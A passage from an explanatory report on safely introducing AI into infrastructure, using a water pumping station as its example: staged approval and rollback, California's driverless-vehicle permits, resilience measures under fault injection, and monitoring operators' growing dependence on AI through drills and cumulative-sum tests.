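| The level reaches 2.25 m, the pressure shutdown acts or the fallback fails | Switched off | Someone independent of the vendor reviews the case, then it passes the whole gate again |
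| The vendor updates the model, or the station changes a pump | Back to shadow running | It collects the new evidence that the change requires |
| An operator misses or fails a drill | Back to advisory use on that operator's shifts | The operator completes the drill |
| The approval expires | Back to advisory use | The owner renews it |

An AI that exactly meets the limit has a 20% chance of causing a takeover within three months, so one takeover is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the AI exceeds the limit. The chance of two is 2%. Some takeovers will have other causes, such as a burst main. Engineers can run the same hours in the simulator with the old controller, and not count the takeover against the AI if the old controller would have triggered the monitor too.

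Each approval expires, so the AI stays in use only if the owner decides to renew it. The first approval lasts three months. If those months pass without a mishap and the owner's 92% confidence in the protection is justified, the horizon is 15 months, so the owner can approve another year. Lowering the 2.8 m limit or leaving the station unstaffed at night would each be a further stage with its own gate.

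Any operator may order a rollback without asking permission or giving a reason, but only the owner's engineers may reverse it. The weekly handover tests show whether the rollback equipment works, and the drills show whether the staff can run the station afterwards.

### California's permits for driverless vehicles

California issues permits for autonomous vehicles on public roads in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that cover trucks over 10,000 pounds for the first time. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial use.

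| Minimum test distance | Light vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| With a safety driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| Without a driver | 50,000 miles | 500,000 miles |
| After a change in the permitted operating conditions | 25,000 more | 250,000 more |

The first two rows come from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), and the last comes from its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the text of the rules. In each testing phase, truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of the miles outside California if they supply the same reports.

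These distances prove little by themselves. Even if a car completed all 100,000 miles without a serious failure, this would show, with 95% confidence, only that it has fewer than one such failure per 33,000 miles on average. Showing that it causes fatal accidents no more often than human drivers do would take 2,750 times as many miles. The rules also do not require the miles to be free of failures. Companies have to report collisions, hard braking and system failures, and the DMV judges the record.

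The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. According to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, the safety case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to assess it. The DMV must find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. This lets the regulator use its judgement but leaves companies unsure what evidence will be enough.

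Evidence loses value when conditions change, so the rules require extra testing distance after some changes. Covington counts seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, from the level of automation to the days of operation. The extra distance is always half of one testing phase, however large the change. A calculation like that of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues would require less after a small change and more after a large one, but a fixed distance is much easier to enforce.

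California can also roll back part of a permit. The DMV may limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it operates. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that the DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to robotaxis driving through construction zones. Waymo's cars have a record of far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but an excellent average can hide a weakness in one setting. The station counts hours in storms and droughts separately for the same reason.

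The truck rules are in force, but in August 2026 the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, sued to overturn them (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). Days later, Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test autonomous trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

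### When waiting costs lives

If the AI would prevent deaths, delaying it for long tests lets some of those deaths happen. Kalra and Groves made this argument for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study from RAND, an American research institute. They compared introducing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, because even slightly safer cars prevent some deaths each year and the cars improve with use.

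Suppose human drivers in a region cause 1,000 deaths a year. Replacing them all with cars that are 10% safer saves 100 lives a year, so waiting five years leads to 500 more deaths.

That conclusion depends on knowing that the cars are safer. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, observe that the RAND study treated the cars' safety at introduction as perfectly known and only their later improvement as uncertain. In practice, nobody knows how safe the cars will be at introduction. If they turn out to be 20% more dangerous than human drivers, they will cause 200 extra deaths a year in the region. Given that risk, early introduction saves lives on average over the same five years only if the chance of that outcome is below one in three.

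Koopman and Wagner consider proof unattainable before large-scale use, and they do not conclude that companies should wait for it. They imagine a company that simulates ten billion miles using 100 million miles of recorded driving, then checks the simulation with ten million miles on real roads. Rare events could still cause trouble. A type of event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings, and there may be many such types.

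They would accept deployment under uncertainty on four conditions. The company must have tested as much as is practicable, with results that lead it to expect acceptable safety. It must have followed established engineering standards where they exist. After deployment, it must track near misses and other warning signs and correct their causes without waiting for fatal crashes. It must also have a strong safety culture, which rules out releasing a poor product on the promise that updates will fix it.

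With early feedback, much weaker evidence can justify early introduction. If the company in the example discovers within a year that its cars are more dangerous, and withdraws them, the mistake causes 200 deaths instead of 1,000. Early introduction then saves lives on average unless the chance that the cars are more dangerous exceeds about 70%.

This reasoning holds only if near misses are much more common than accidents and share their causes, and if the company acts on them even when that is expensive. The company is more likely to do so when a regulator can restrict its permit, as California's did.

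There is little reason to rush the station's pump controller, because another year of testing wastes some of the town's electricity but causes no deaths. There is more reason to hurry with an AI that detects burst mains, since a missed burst can leave fire hydrants without pressure. That AI only has to alert the operators, so the station could introduce it early without giving it any control over the pumps.

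## Measuring resilience with AI working, switched off and failed

One row of the pumping station's stage gate requires the station to recover from a staged fault at least as fast as it did before the AI was introduced, even when the AI is off or has failed. Counting hours without a takeover can't test this, because nothing goes wrong in most of those hours. The owner has to cause faults deliberately, record how far service falls and how long it stays down, and compare the results with the station's performance before the AI.

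### Turning the resilience curve into numbers

Let *S*(*t*) be the share of the town's demand that the station meets at proper pressure at time *t*, so that full service is 1. If a disturbance begins at *t*₀ and the recording ends at *t*₁, the resilience loss is

$$L=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\bigl(1-S(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

When time is measured in hours, *L* is the number of hours of full supply the town has lost. If 30% of the demand goes unmet for two hours, the loss is 0.6 hours, the same as if the whole town had gone without water for 36 minutes.

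Three other figures describe the shape of the curve. The depth of the drop is the service level just before the disturbance minus the lowest level during it. The second figure is that lowest level itself, which the owner can compare with the minimum the town needs. The time to recover runs from the start of the disturbance until service returns to an agreed level, such as 95%, and stays at or above it for an hour, so that a brief rebound doesn't count as a recovery.

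Depth and lowest service differ when the plant is already in difficulty. A station that falls from meeting 80% of demand to 50% has the same depth, 30 percentage points, as one that falls from 100% to 70%, but its lowest service is worse.

Two systems can lose the same amount of service but face very different danger. If one town loses 10% of its water supply for ten hours and another loses all of it for one hour, both lose the equivalent of one hour's full supply. People on upper floors in the first town have weak showers, while the second town has dry fire hydrants and dirty groundwater can seep into its depressurized pipes. The harm from a 10% loss also depends on who goes short. It could be a slight shortage for everyone or ten hours without water for one district that includes the hospital, so the owner should record service to critical customers separately.

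At a station with a reservoir, the loss can also be zero while the station gets weaker, because stored water keeps the curve flat until the reserve is gone. The results should therefore also include the lowest water level.

Instead of the loss *L*, many researchers report the area under the curve divided by the area under full service. For a recording of length *T*, this ratio equals 1 − *L*/*T*, so it depends on the recording time. A loss of 0.6 hours gives a score of 0.975 over a day and 0.85 over four hours. The ratio is most misleading when each recording stops as soon as that system recovers. Losing 30% of supply for two hours and losing 30% for half an hour then both score 0.7, although the first loss is four times as large. A fair comparison needs one fixed recording time, long enough for the slowest system to recover.

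### The four conditions

The owner tests whether the AI has done harm by applying the same disturbance to the station in four conditions. In this example, the main pump trips, the standby doesn't start automatically, and the reservoir is already low at the end of a hot day. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that service drops instantly, stays at the lower level, and then returns instantly.

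| Condition | Unmet demand | Duration | Loss (hours of full supply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30% | 2 hours | 0.6 |
| AI working | 30% | 30 minutes | 0.15 |
| AI switched off | 30% | 3 hours | 0.9 |
| AI failed and giving wrong outputs | 50% | 4 hours | 2.0 |

When the AI works, it detects the failing pump early and the technician sets out sooner. When it is switched off, the staff know they must find the fault themselves, but they need an hour longer than they used to. When it has failed, its screen keeps showing a normal pump speed, so the staff look for a leak and more of the town loses pressure.

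A vendor would probably compare the first two conditions and report, correctly, that the AI cuts the loss by 75%. Detecting dependence on the AI requires comparing the station before AI with the station when the AI is switched off. The AI plays no part in either condition, so the extra 0.3 hours come from changes in the station itself, such as staff who are out of practice, smaller reserves or an old controller with outdated settings. The further 1.1 hours between "switched off" and "failed" come from being misled by the AI. Drills and larger reserves can reduce the first increase, but reducing the second requires a better monitor.

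Every test must use the same disturbance, but each should start at a reservoir level typical of the condition being tested. If the AI usually keeps the reservoir at 2.4 m, refilling it to 3.0 m before a test gives the station water it wouldn't have in a real emergency. The test with the AI switched off should start at whatever level the AI left the reservoir.

### How often the AI can fail before the average gets worse

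The loss of 2.0 hours matters less if the AI seldom fails. If it fails in a share *p* of disturbances, the average loss is

$$0.15\,(1-p)+2.0\,p$$

This equals the old loss of 0.6 hours when *p* = 0.45 ÷ 1.85, or about 24%. If the AI fails in a smaller share of disturbances than that, the town loses less water on average than before.

The limit of a quarter applies to *p*, the share of disturbances in which the AI fails, and the AI's availability on ordinary days is a poor guide to that share. If an AI is out of order 1% of the time and its failures are unrelated to the station's other troubles, it fails in 1% of disturbances and the average loss is 0.17 hours. Suppose instead that three disturbances in ten are power cuts, and that every power cut also stops the AI and leaves its last figures on the screen. The AI then fails in about 31% of disturbances, and the average loss rises to 0.72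 hours. The town is then worse off than it was without the AI, even though the AI still works about 99% of the time.

Backup power for the AI's computer would make failures rarer, but making them obvious with a clear alarm can help just as much. If the staff know at once that the AI has failed, they should do about as well as when it is switched off, with a loss of 0.9 hours. The AI could then fail in up to 60% of disturbances before the average got worse, and the station with the power cuts would lose 0.38 hours on average.

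The average also hides the worst case, which has more than tripled from 0.6 to 2.0 hours. If the AI fails in 5% of disturbances, the average loss is 0.24 hours, 60% less than before. With four disturbances a year, the town would have a two-hour loss about once every five years. Some owners might reasonably accept that, but it fails the stage gate. The gate can delay an AI that is better on average, but here the owner can use the delay to reduce the two-hour loss with a better alarm and more practice before giving the AI control.

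### Injecting faults

Engineers create these situations on purpose by fault injection, which Jäger and colleagues used on their delivery robot. At the pumping station, engineers would put a small program between the AI and the pump controller. It passes on every command unchanged until the test begins, then alters, delays or blocks commands according to a script and records exactly when it does so. The monitor, the fallback and the staff respond as they would to a real fault.

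| Injected fault | What reaches the pump controller |
|---|---|
| Crash | Nothing |
| Freeze | The last speed, repeated |
| Delay | Correct speeds, ten minutes late |
| Plausible error | Speeds that deliver 10% too little water |
| Wrong reading | Sensible speeds for a level that isn't the real one |

A crash is the easiest fault to inject and the easiest to notice, so a test that includes only crashes will make the station look more resilient than it is. A plausible error is more dangerous. If the town uses 600 cubic metres an hour and the AI delivers 10% too little, the reservoir falls by 6 cm an hour. A monitor with a switch point of 2.15 m would not react for 14 hours. If the main pump trips in the thirteenth hour, the staff have about 20 cm of water left instead of a metre. Some tests should therefore inject the AI's fault first and the plant's fault several hours later.

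The owner can't cut off a town's water to measure resilience, so most runs have to be done in a simulator, and fewer on a hardware-in-the-loop rig with real operators. A few can be done at the live station if engineers treat a higher water level, such as 2.7 m, as if it were 2.0 m and calculate how much service the town would have lost. Staff drills follow the principles for practising without AI.

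### How many runs

The same disturbance can have different effects each time, because demand varies and some crews notice the problem sooner than others. In the talk *Cyber Resilience*, Kott (2022), chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, outlined a procedure for testing military vehicles. The vehicle carries out a typical mission of about 30 minutes while an automated system attacks its computers. Testers record the vehicle's performance over time, then repeat the mission perhaps ten times with random variations.

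Ten runs per condition can be too few to detect a small difference. If the losses at the pumping station vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 hours, the difference between two ten-run averages has a 95% margin of error of about 0.38 hours. The owner could recognise the two-hour loss, but could not tell the 0.9 hours with the AI switched off from the original 0.6. The owner would need about 30 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

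Pairing the runs reduces the number needed. If the simulator uses the same random demand and moment of failure in two conditions, both runs will tend to be easy or hard together, so the difference between their results varies less. With a correlation of 0.75 between the paired results, about nine pairs would be enough. Pairing is harder with people, because a crew that has already found the fault will find it faster the second time. Different crews should therefore face the same fault, and the order of the conditions should vary.

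*How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (Ligo, Kott and Linkov, 2021) points out that red-team exercises, in which specialists attack a real system to assess its resilience, are usually run only once because they are expensive. A single result doesn't allow statistical conclusions. Simulations are easier to repeat, but they cover only the threats and connections that their designers know about.

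Repeated runs also have to test the same thing each time, which is difficult with agents built on language models because their behaviour can vary between runs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) identifies eight assumptions behind established test methods that such agents challenge, including that the system is stable. The paper derives these problems from the properties of the agents and has no operational tests to support its analysis. Still, an owner who uses a language-model agent in pump control should expect to need more runs and to repeat them after every update.

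### Recording the baseline before the first stage

The owner can measure the original station only before introducing AI. Switching the AI off later doesn't restore that station, because the staff, the reserves and the old controller's settings may all have changed. If the owner in the example had never recorded the original 0.6 hours, the 0.9 hours with the AI switched off would look normal, and the owner would credit the AI with cutting the loss by 83%.

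Baseline resilience has to be measured before the first stage, in which the AI only analyses records, because managers may change how they run the plant as soon as they see good forecasts.

A baseline is most useful if it includes the raw measurements. With the level, flow and pressure for every minute, engineers can later calculate measures that nobody had thought of when the baseline was recorded. They also need the script of each disturbance, the starting level, the names of the crew and the versions of the controller and the simulator. With these records, they can repeat the baseline runs with the old controller if they later correct an error in the simulator.

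Even with a careful baseline, the tests before AI always take place earlier than the others, so anything else that changed in between could explain a difference. In three years a town grows, pipes age and experienced operators retire. The Polish colonoscopy study had the same problem when its centres began to see more patients. Comparing the station with a similar one that doesn't adopt AI would help to separate the effect of AI from these other changes. If the second station's loss rises from 0.6 to 0.8 hours over the same years, the AI probably accounts for only a third of the increase at the first.

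### The US Army's truck experiments

The US Army Research Laboratory has measured how well a simulated truck copes with cyber attacks. Autonomous software, which need not use machine learning, defends the truck. But the researchers, like the pumping station's owner, needed to know whether adding an automatic component makes the whole system more resilient.

In *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience*, Ellis, Parker and colleagues (2023) connected real vehicle control units to a six-wheeled truck simulated in a video-game engine. A program between the two could read, change, add or drop messages. The researchers used it to imitate malware that stops the truck from turning off its cooling fan. The fan uses about 50 horsepower, which reduces the torque available to the wheels by about a quarter. The defence monitored the coolant temperature, waited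 to confirm that the anomaly persisted, and then reinstalled the fan controller's software, which made the controller unavailable for 20 seconds.

The attack started 283 seconds into one 800-second run and 619 seconds into another. Compared with a run without an attack, the area under the fuel-efficiency curve was 10.76% smaller in the first run and 11.42% smaller in the second. The similar results are encouraging, but two runs are only a demonstration. The percentages also cover only the period in which the curves differed, and would be lower over the full 800 seconds.

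Validating a measure of resilience takes many more runs, which Ellis and colleagues considered too expensive to do with real vehicles. *Quantitative Measurement of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes a test bed for systematically repeating such experiments as a truck drives along its route.

Ellis and colleagues kept the defence active in both attack runs they report, so the results show how well the defended truck copes with an attack, but not whether the defence helped. This gap matters because Kott had warned that additional defences might decrease resilience and had listed checking for this as a use for the measurements. Of the conditions described for the pumping station, Ellis and colleagues tested only the one in which the added component is working.

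The mathematical model that accompanies the experiments doesn't fill the gap. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, describe the truck's performance *F* with the equation

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(F_N-F)\,B-F\,M$$

Here *F*ₙ is normal performance, *M* is the strength of the attack and *B* is the strength of everything that helps the truck recover. The attack takes away a share of the remaining performance, and the recovery restores a share of what is missing. If *M* and *B* stay constant, performance settles at *F*ₙ*B* ÷ (*M* + *B*), so a recovery three times as strong as the attack leaves the truck at 75% of normal performance. Kott and colleagues assume that *B* is never negative because they expect a defence to help or at least do no harm. An owner testing whether the AI makes recovery worse can't make that assumption.

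### A robot that learns from people

The truck's defence stayed the same during a run, but some AI keeps learning while it works, so its resilience can change during a test. *Modeling Resilience of Collaborative AI Systems* (Rimawi and Todescato, 2024) studies a robotic arm that sorts red, green and blue objects into boxes. The arm learns by watching a person and asks for help when its confidence in a colour is below 0.40. Its score is the share of the last five objects it sorted without help.

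After the robot had learned the task, the researchers switched off the lights above the conveyor belt. The score fell to zero, and the robot had to learn the colours again in the dark. While relearning them, it needed a person for 44 of 82 objects. Once it had recovered, the researchers switched the lights back on, and the score dropped again because the robot had adapted to the dark.

That second drop is the most useful finding for other systems, although it comes from one run of 208 objects. The end of a disturbance can also disrupt a system. If an AI at the pumping station kept learning while a gauge read 20 cm too high, it might make errors once a technician repaired the gauge. The recording therefore has to continue well after the repair.

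The score has two limitations as a measure of resilience. It measures how independently the robot works, so it can fall to zero even when a person sorts every object correctly and the service doesn't suffer. The standard for recovery was also low. The researchers set it at 0.40, the lowest score from the robot's normal period, so a robot that needed help with three objects out of five could count as recovered.

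Rimawi's doctoral dissertation, *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), extended this work. It divides the robot's performance into a steady state before the disturbance, a disruptive state in which performance falls and recovers, and a final state after someone has removed the cause. Rimawi also added software agents that choose how the robot should recover, and tested them in four experiments on the real robot and more than 800 simulated experiments for each type of agent. The simulated disturbances were darkness and an attack that altered the camera images.

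Rimawi compared the agents with the same robot following its built-in rules. The agents shortened recovery, made performance steadier and reduced the need for human help, and those trained by reinforcement learning did best. They also used more computing power and so caused higher carbon emissions. The results are good evidence for choosing between agents, but they don't show how a sorting line with a failed robot compares with one that never had a robot.

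### FAIREST

Time to recover is a single figure, but restoring a service takes several steps. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (FAIREST, 2025), from the US systems engineering research centre SERC, helps testers plan for each step. A team at Virginia Tech developed it for the US defence department. It has nine elements in three phases, which cover planning for resilience, the system's response, and how people and AI work together.

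SERC's summary *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026) lists requirements that testers can check, including detecting degraded performance, finding the cause, responding, evaluating the response and testing again. Other requirements concern whether the operators are ready and how confident they are.

At the pumping station, the four hours with a failed AI might consist of two and a half hours before anyone doubts the screen, half an hour to find the stopped pump and an hour to start the standby. Starting the standby faster would save at most an hour, while a better alarm could save more than two. A test that records only the total time would not show where the delay occurs.

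The team demonstrated FAIREST in a simulation in which several agents cross a minefield in poor visibility. The agents encountered fewer mines with the framework's strategy than with the degraded model. The demonstration doesn't compare these results with a crossing without AI, and SERC leaves it to future research to set the values that a system should reach. FAIREST can therefore help an owner decide what to measure, but not what result to require.

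### A repair time of 8 minutes instead of 45

Some studies claim large gains in resilience from AI. Lizos, Maglaras and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Resilience of AI-Driven Critical Network Infrastructure under Cyber-Physical Threats*, simulated attacks on 5G and 6G mobile networks. They report an average repair time of 8 minutes with their AI framework and 45 minutes without it. The AI detected an attack in 3 seconds, while the conventional system could take up to 15 minutes.

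The two systems differ in more than their use of AI. The 45 minutes are for manual recovery, and the 15 minutes allow for operators reading through logs. A network simulator contains no operators, so these times are presumably assumptions rather than measurements. The result mainly compares automatic with manual recovery, and conventional software that switches to a backup automatically might also take much less than 45 minutes.

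The framework also contains fixed rules that block dangerous settings and a rollback function that restores the last settings that worked, neither of which is AI. Lizos and colleagues don't report results for these parts alone, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the AI. They averaged one set of simulations over 20 runs, but for the set with the repair times they don't report the number of runs or the variation between them.

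The largest omission is the AI's own failure. The simulated attacks included poisoned data for the AI that detects anomalies, which is more than many studies test, but the rest of the framework was working and could compensate. There are no results with the AI switched off or with wrong outputs that go uncaught. Suppose a failed AI would stretch the repair to three hours because the operators had come to rely on it. The average repair would then take longer than before if the AI failed in more than 22% of attacks, and an intelligent attacker would try to disable the AI first.

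Even a large improvement may not be enough. Under attack, the network with AI lost 4 to 5% of its data packets, compared with more than 15% for the conventional one. Lizos and colleagues note that the recommended limit for critical services is below 1%. An owner who only compared the two networks would miss that both exceeded this limit.

### The case against a single score

Engineers who measure resilience often object to reducing it to one number. Kott and colleagues, who use the area under the curve themselves, say this total reveals little about the underlying process. A system that resists an attack well but recovers slowly can score the same as one that collapses but recovers immediately.

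Their equation is one answer because it gives separate values for damage and recovery. For the truck's fan, they estimated an attack strength of 0.008 in both runs and a recovery strength of 0.048 in one and 0.046 in the other. But such estimates need a lot of data. Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, generated ten artificial runs from known values, then tried to estimate those values from the runs. The fitted curve followed the data well, but one estimate was 0.5227 instead of 0.00675, about 77 times too high. Depth, lowest service and time to recover are cruder measures, but engineers can read them directly from the curve.

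Combining scores for several goals can also hide a complete failure in one of them. Ellis and colleagues propose squaring the score for each goal, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Suppose a station has two equally important goals, supplying water to homes and supplying water to hydrants. If it fully meets the first and completely fails the second, its combined score is 0.71, slightly higher than the 0.70 it would get for meeting both at 70%.

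A main measure can still be useful, since an owner eventually has to decide whether to keep the AI. Kott cites a 2016 evaluation of 23 possible measures against 19 criteria, which found that the best single measure was the expected availability of the required capability. Its advantage is that it measures the service people need. Ligo and colleagues describe a simulated attack that cut a military system's performance by 50% with little effect on its mission, so a score based on the computers alone would have exaggerated the damage. But expected availability is an average, so it can improve while the worst case triples, as with the average loss at the pumping station.

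More fundamentally, every score depends on the disturbances the testers choose. Kott gives examples from the vehicle tests. A route with steeper hills can drastically change the effect of the same attack. A simulator that leaves out fuel consumption will miss an attack that wastes fuel. A sturdy mechanical part can cancel out an attack, making the vehicle's computers appear more resilient than they are.

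At the pumping station, changing one test can reverse the conclusion about whether AI improves resilience. Suppose the owner stages 20 disturbances, and the AI fails in every power cut and works in all the others. If four of the 20 are power cuts, the average loss is 0.52 hours, which is better than the 0.6 hours before AI. If five are power cuts, it is 0.61 hours, which is worse. The owner could therefore get the result they wanted by choosing the mix of tests, without falsifying any data.

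The owner should report several measures and decide on the tests before anyone knows the results. For each of the four conditions, the owner publishes the average loss, the largest loss, the lowest service, the lowest water level and the time to recover. Before the baseline tests, the owner sets out the list of disturbances, the number of runs, the recording time and the pass marks in a signed document. The mix of disturbances should match the station's own records, so if a quarter of its past emergencies were power cuts, a quarter of the tests should be too. The owner can then recalculate the average loss for other plausible mixes. If the AI looks better only when power cuts are rare, the decision depends on how reliable the town's electricity is, which the owner should investigate next.

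Kott also suggests ways to test the measure itself. Repeated series should give about the same result, similar missions should give similar results, a much stronger attack should lower the score and a much stronger defence should raise it. The AI shouldn't be used as the stronger defence in the last check, because the tests are supposed to show whether it is a defence at all. The station should instead use an improvement that nobody doubts, such as a second standby pump. If that doesn't reduce the measured loss in a pump failure, something is wrong with the test.

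If the tests never change, a vendor who knows them can tune the AI to pass, and the list will be limited to tests chosen before anyone had seen how this AI fails. The owner can keep most of the tests the same for comparison and add a few each year that the vendor doesn't know about, including tests for every failure revealed by shadow running or live operation. The owner should also run each new test on the old controller in the simulator, using the baseline settings. This gives an approximate figure for how well the station would have coped before AI, though it can't reproduce how the operators of that time would have responded.

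## Detecting growing dependence on AI in normal operation

Staged faults measure resilience directly, but a full series takes so much preparation that the pumping station might run only one a year. Between series, operators get out of practice, the vendor sends updates and managers find new jobs for the AI. Real emergencies are too rare to reveal the resulting change in resilience. Detecting a rise in the average loss from 0.6 to 0.9 hours takes about 30 disturbances, which would take seven and a half years at four serious ones a year. The AI would also be working during most of them, which would hide the station's dependence on it.

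Dietterich, drawing on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem, with the people and organisations that build, run and regulate the system as the controller. They have to correct disturbances such as budget cuts and staff reductions, and systems tend to drift towards the edge of safety. A controller needs frequent readings, so the owner needs to take measurements during normal operation.

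### Routine signals and how they mislead

| Signal | What a change for the worse suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from safety limits | The AI is using up the reserve | The average can hold steady while the low points sink |
| Fallback activations | The AI meets more situations it can't handle | A noisy gauge adds activations, and a faulty monitor removes them |
| Operator overrides | The AI makes more mistakes | Fewer overrides may mean better AI or less checking |
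| Near misses | A new kind of failure is developing | Staff may stop reporting them, or quietly prevent them |
| Recovery time after small upsets | The plant corrects itself more slowly | With the AI on, the figure describes the AI and not the fallback |
| Manual-drill times | Operators are losing skill | Operators may get better at the drill but not at emergencies |
| Functions that no longer run without AI | The station has lost a fallback | A fallback may exist only on paper |

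To track distance from the limits, the station should record each day's lowest water level and subtract 2.0 m, the lowest safe level. The monitor's switch point is a poor reference because the owner can change it. If the owner lowers it from 2.25 m to 2.15 m, the measured distance grows by 10 cm even though the reservoir holds no more water.

Overrides are the hardest signal to interpret. Suppose the AI makes one recommendation an hour, or 8,760 a year, and operators reject only unsafe ones. Suppose also that overrides fall by two-thirds in the second year.

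| | Unsafe recommendations | Overrides | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 175 | 131 | 44 |
| Second year, if the AI improved | 59 | 44 | 15 |
| Second year, if operators check less | 175 | 44 | 131 |

The 44 overrides could mean that the station has become three times safer or three times more dangerous. The simulator test with planted errors can show which. Operators' decision times are a clue that is easier to get. If the typical decision has shortened from two minutes to five seconds, the operators have probably stopped checking.

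Dietterich recommends counting near misses from a known hazard by putting a margin around the dangerous state and having a sensor record each time the system enters that margin. At the station, the margin could be any level below 2.3 m.

This count leaves out cases where someone steps in before the level reaches the margin. For these, Dietterich suggests using Judea Pearl's theory of causality to calculate what would have happened without the intervention. For a reservoir, engineers can simply rerun the event in the simulator without the operator's action. If the level was 2.4 m and falling by 10 cm an hour when the operator started the standby pump, the simulated level enters the margin after an hour and reaches the switch point of 2.15 m after two and a half, so the engineers record a near miss. They should count these simulated near misses separately from the ones staff report, since a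 fall in reports may only mean that staff are tired of filling in forms.

When an AI fails less often, staff can become more dependent on it. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, propose tracking AI with conventional measures such as the mean time between failures. If that time rises from one month to one year, staff get a twelfth as much unplanned practice at working without the AI. An owner who tracks this measure should schedule more drills as the time between failures increases.

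### Functions that no longer run without AI

To find functions that have lost their fallback, the owner can keep a list of every job the AI does and when the station last did each one without it.

| Function | Last run without the AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pump speeds | Last week | The old controller ran the pumps for a day |
| Planning the day's pumping | Last month | An operator made a workable plan in 40 minutes |
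| Forecasting demand | 14 months ago | The spreadsheet left out a new housing estate |
| Finding leaks | Never since the AI arrived | The engineer who knew how has retired |

Only two of the four functions here have a recent, successful test. This count gives every function equal weight, so the owner also needs to know which ones would affect the town within hours if they were lost. Some dependence is indirect. If the old controller now takes its demand figures from the AI's forecast, it may start without the AI but run badly.

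New York has begun to collect part of this information. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The order opens an inquiry, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit in its headline. Utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks (Utility Dive, *AI in the Power Sector*). The commission's concerns include invented outputs, cyber attacks and "functional brittleness".

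The utilities must report twice a year and say whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). Known uses include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of vegetation, so most seem to involve monitoring or advice. The first filings were due in mid-November, but no public account of them seems to have appeared by early December.

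Repeated inventories should show how quickly AI is spreading, but they can't show how much a utility depends on it. Two utilities could both report that AI predicts their outages, even though only one still has staff who can predict them without it. The commission could assess this dependence by asking when each function last ran without AI, and for how long.

### Detecting slower drills with a cumulative sum

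Drill times vary so much that one slow drill means little, and a gradual decline can go on for years before any single result looks alarming. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become convincing. After each drill, the owner calculates

$$S_n=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{n-1}+x_n-\mu_0-k\bigr),\qquad S_0=0$$

Here *x*ₙ is the latest drill time and μ₀ is the average drill time before AI was introduced. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and engineers usually set it to half the slowdown they want to detect. A fast drill lowers the sum, but never below zero, so good results from years ago can't offset a recent decline. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a limit *h*.

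Suppose the drill is to find a stuck gauge with the AI switched off. Before AI was introduced, this took 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The owner wants to detect a slowdown of 5 minutes, so they set the allowance to half that, 2.5, and the alarm at 20.

| Drill | Time (minutes) | Time minus 22.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 27 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
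| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 21 |

The fourth drill triggers the alarm, although none of the four times is more than two standard deviations above the average. The sum was last at zero just before drill 1, so the decline probably began around then. The owner can check what changed at the station in that period.

If drill times follow a bell curve and don't influence one another, these settings give a false alarm about once in 340 drills. They detect a lasting slowdown of 5 minutes after about eight drills on average. A rule that raises an alarm only when a single drill takes nearly 34 minutes or more has the same false-alarm rate but takes about 25 drills on average to detect the same slowdown.

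These figures depend on an accurate baseline. If the true average before AI was 21.25 minutes instead of 20, false alarms occur about once every 75 drills. An average of ten drills can easily be wrong by that much, so the owner should run more than ten drills before introducing AI.

The owner also has to decide whether to add up times for the whole team or for each operator. A station with four drills a month could detect a general decline in about two months. But if each of its 12 operators has a drill only once every three months, detecting one person's decline takes about two years, and combining everyone's times may hide it. Subtracting each operator's baseline helps, because otherwise a month when the slowest operators have their drills can look like a loss of skill. A single drill that the team can't finish should be enough to raise the alarm.

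### Rising variance and autocorrelation

The station has too few drills to detect a sudden change quickly, but it records the water level every minute. Some researchers look for a loss of resilience in such records by measuring how quickly small deviations fade. Suppose a deviation from the target level follows

$$x_{t+1}=\varphi x_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

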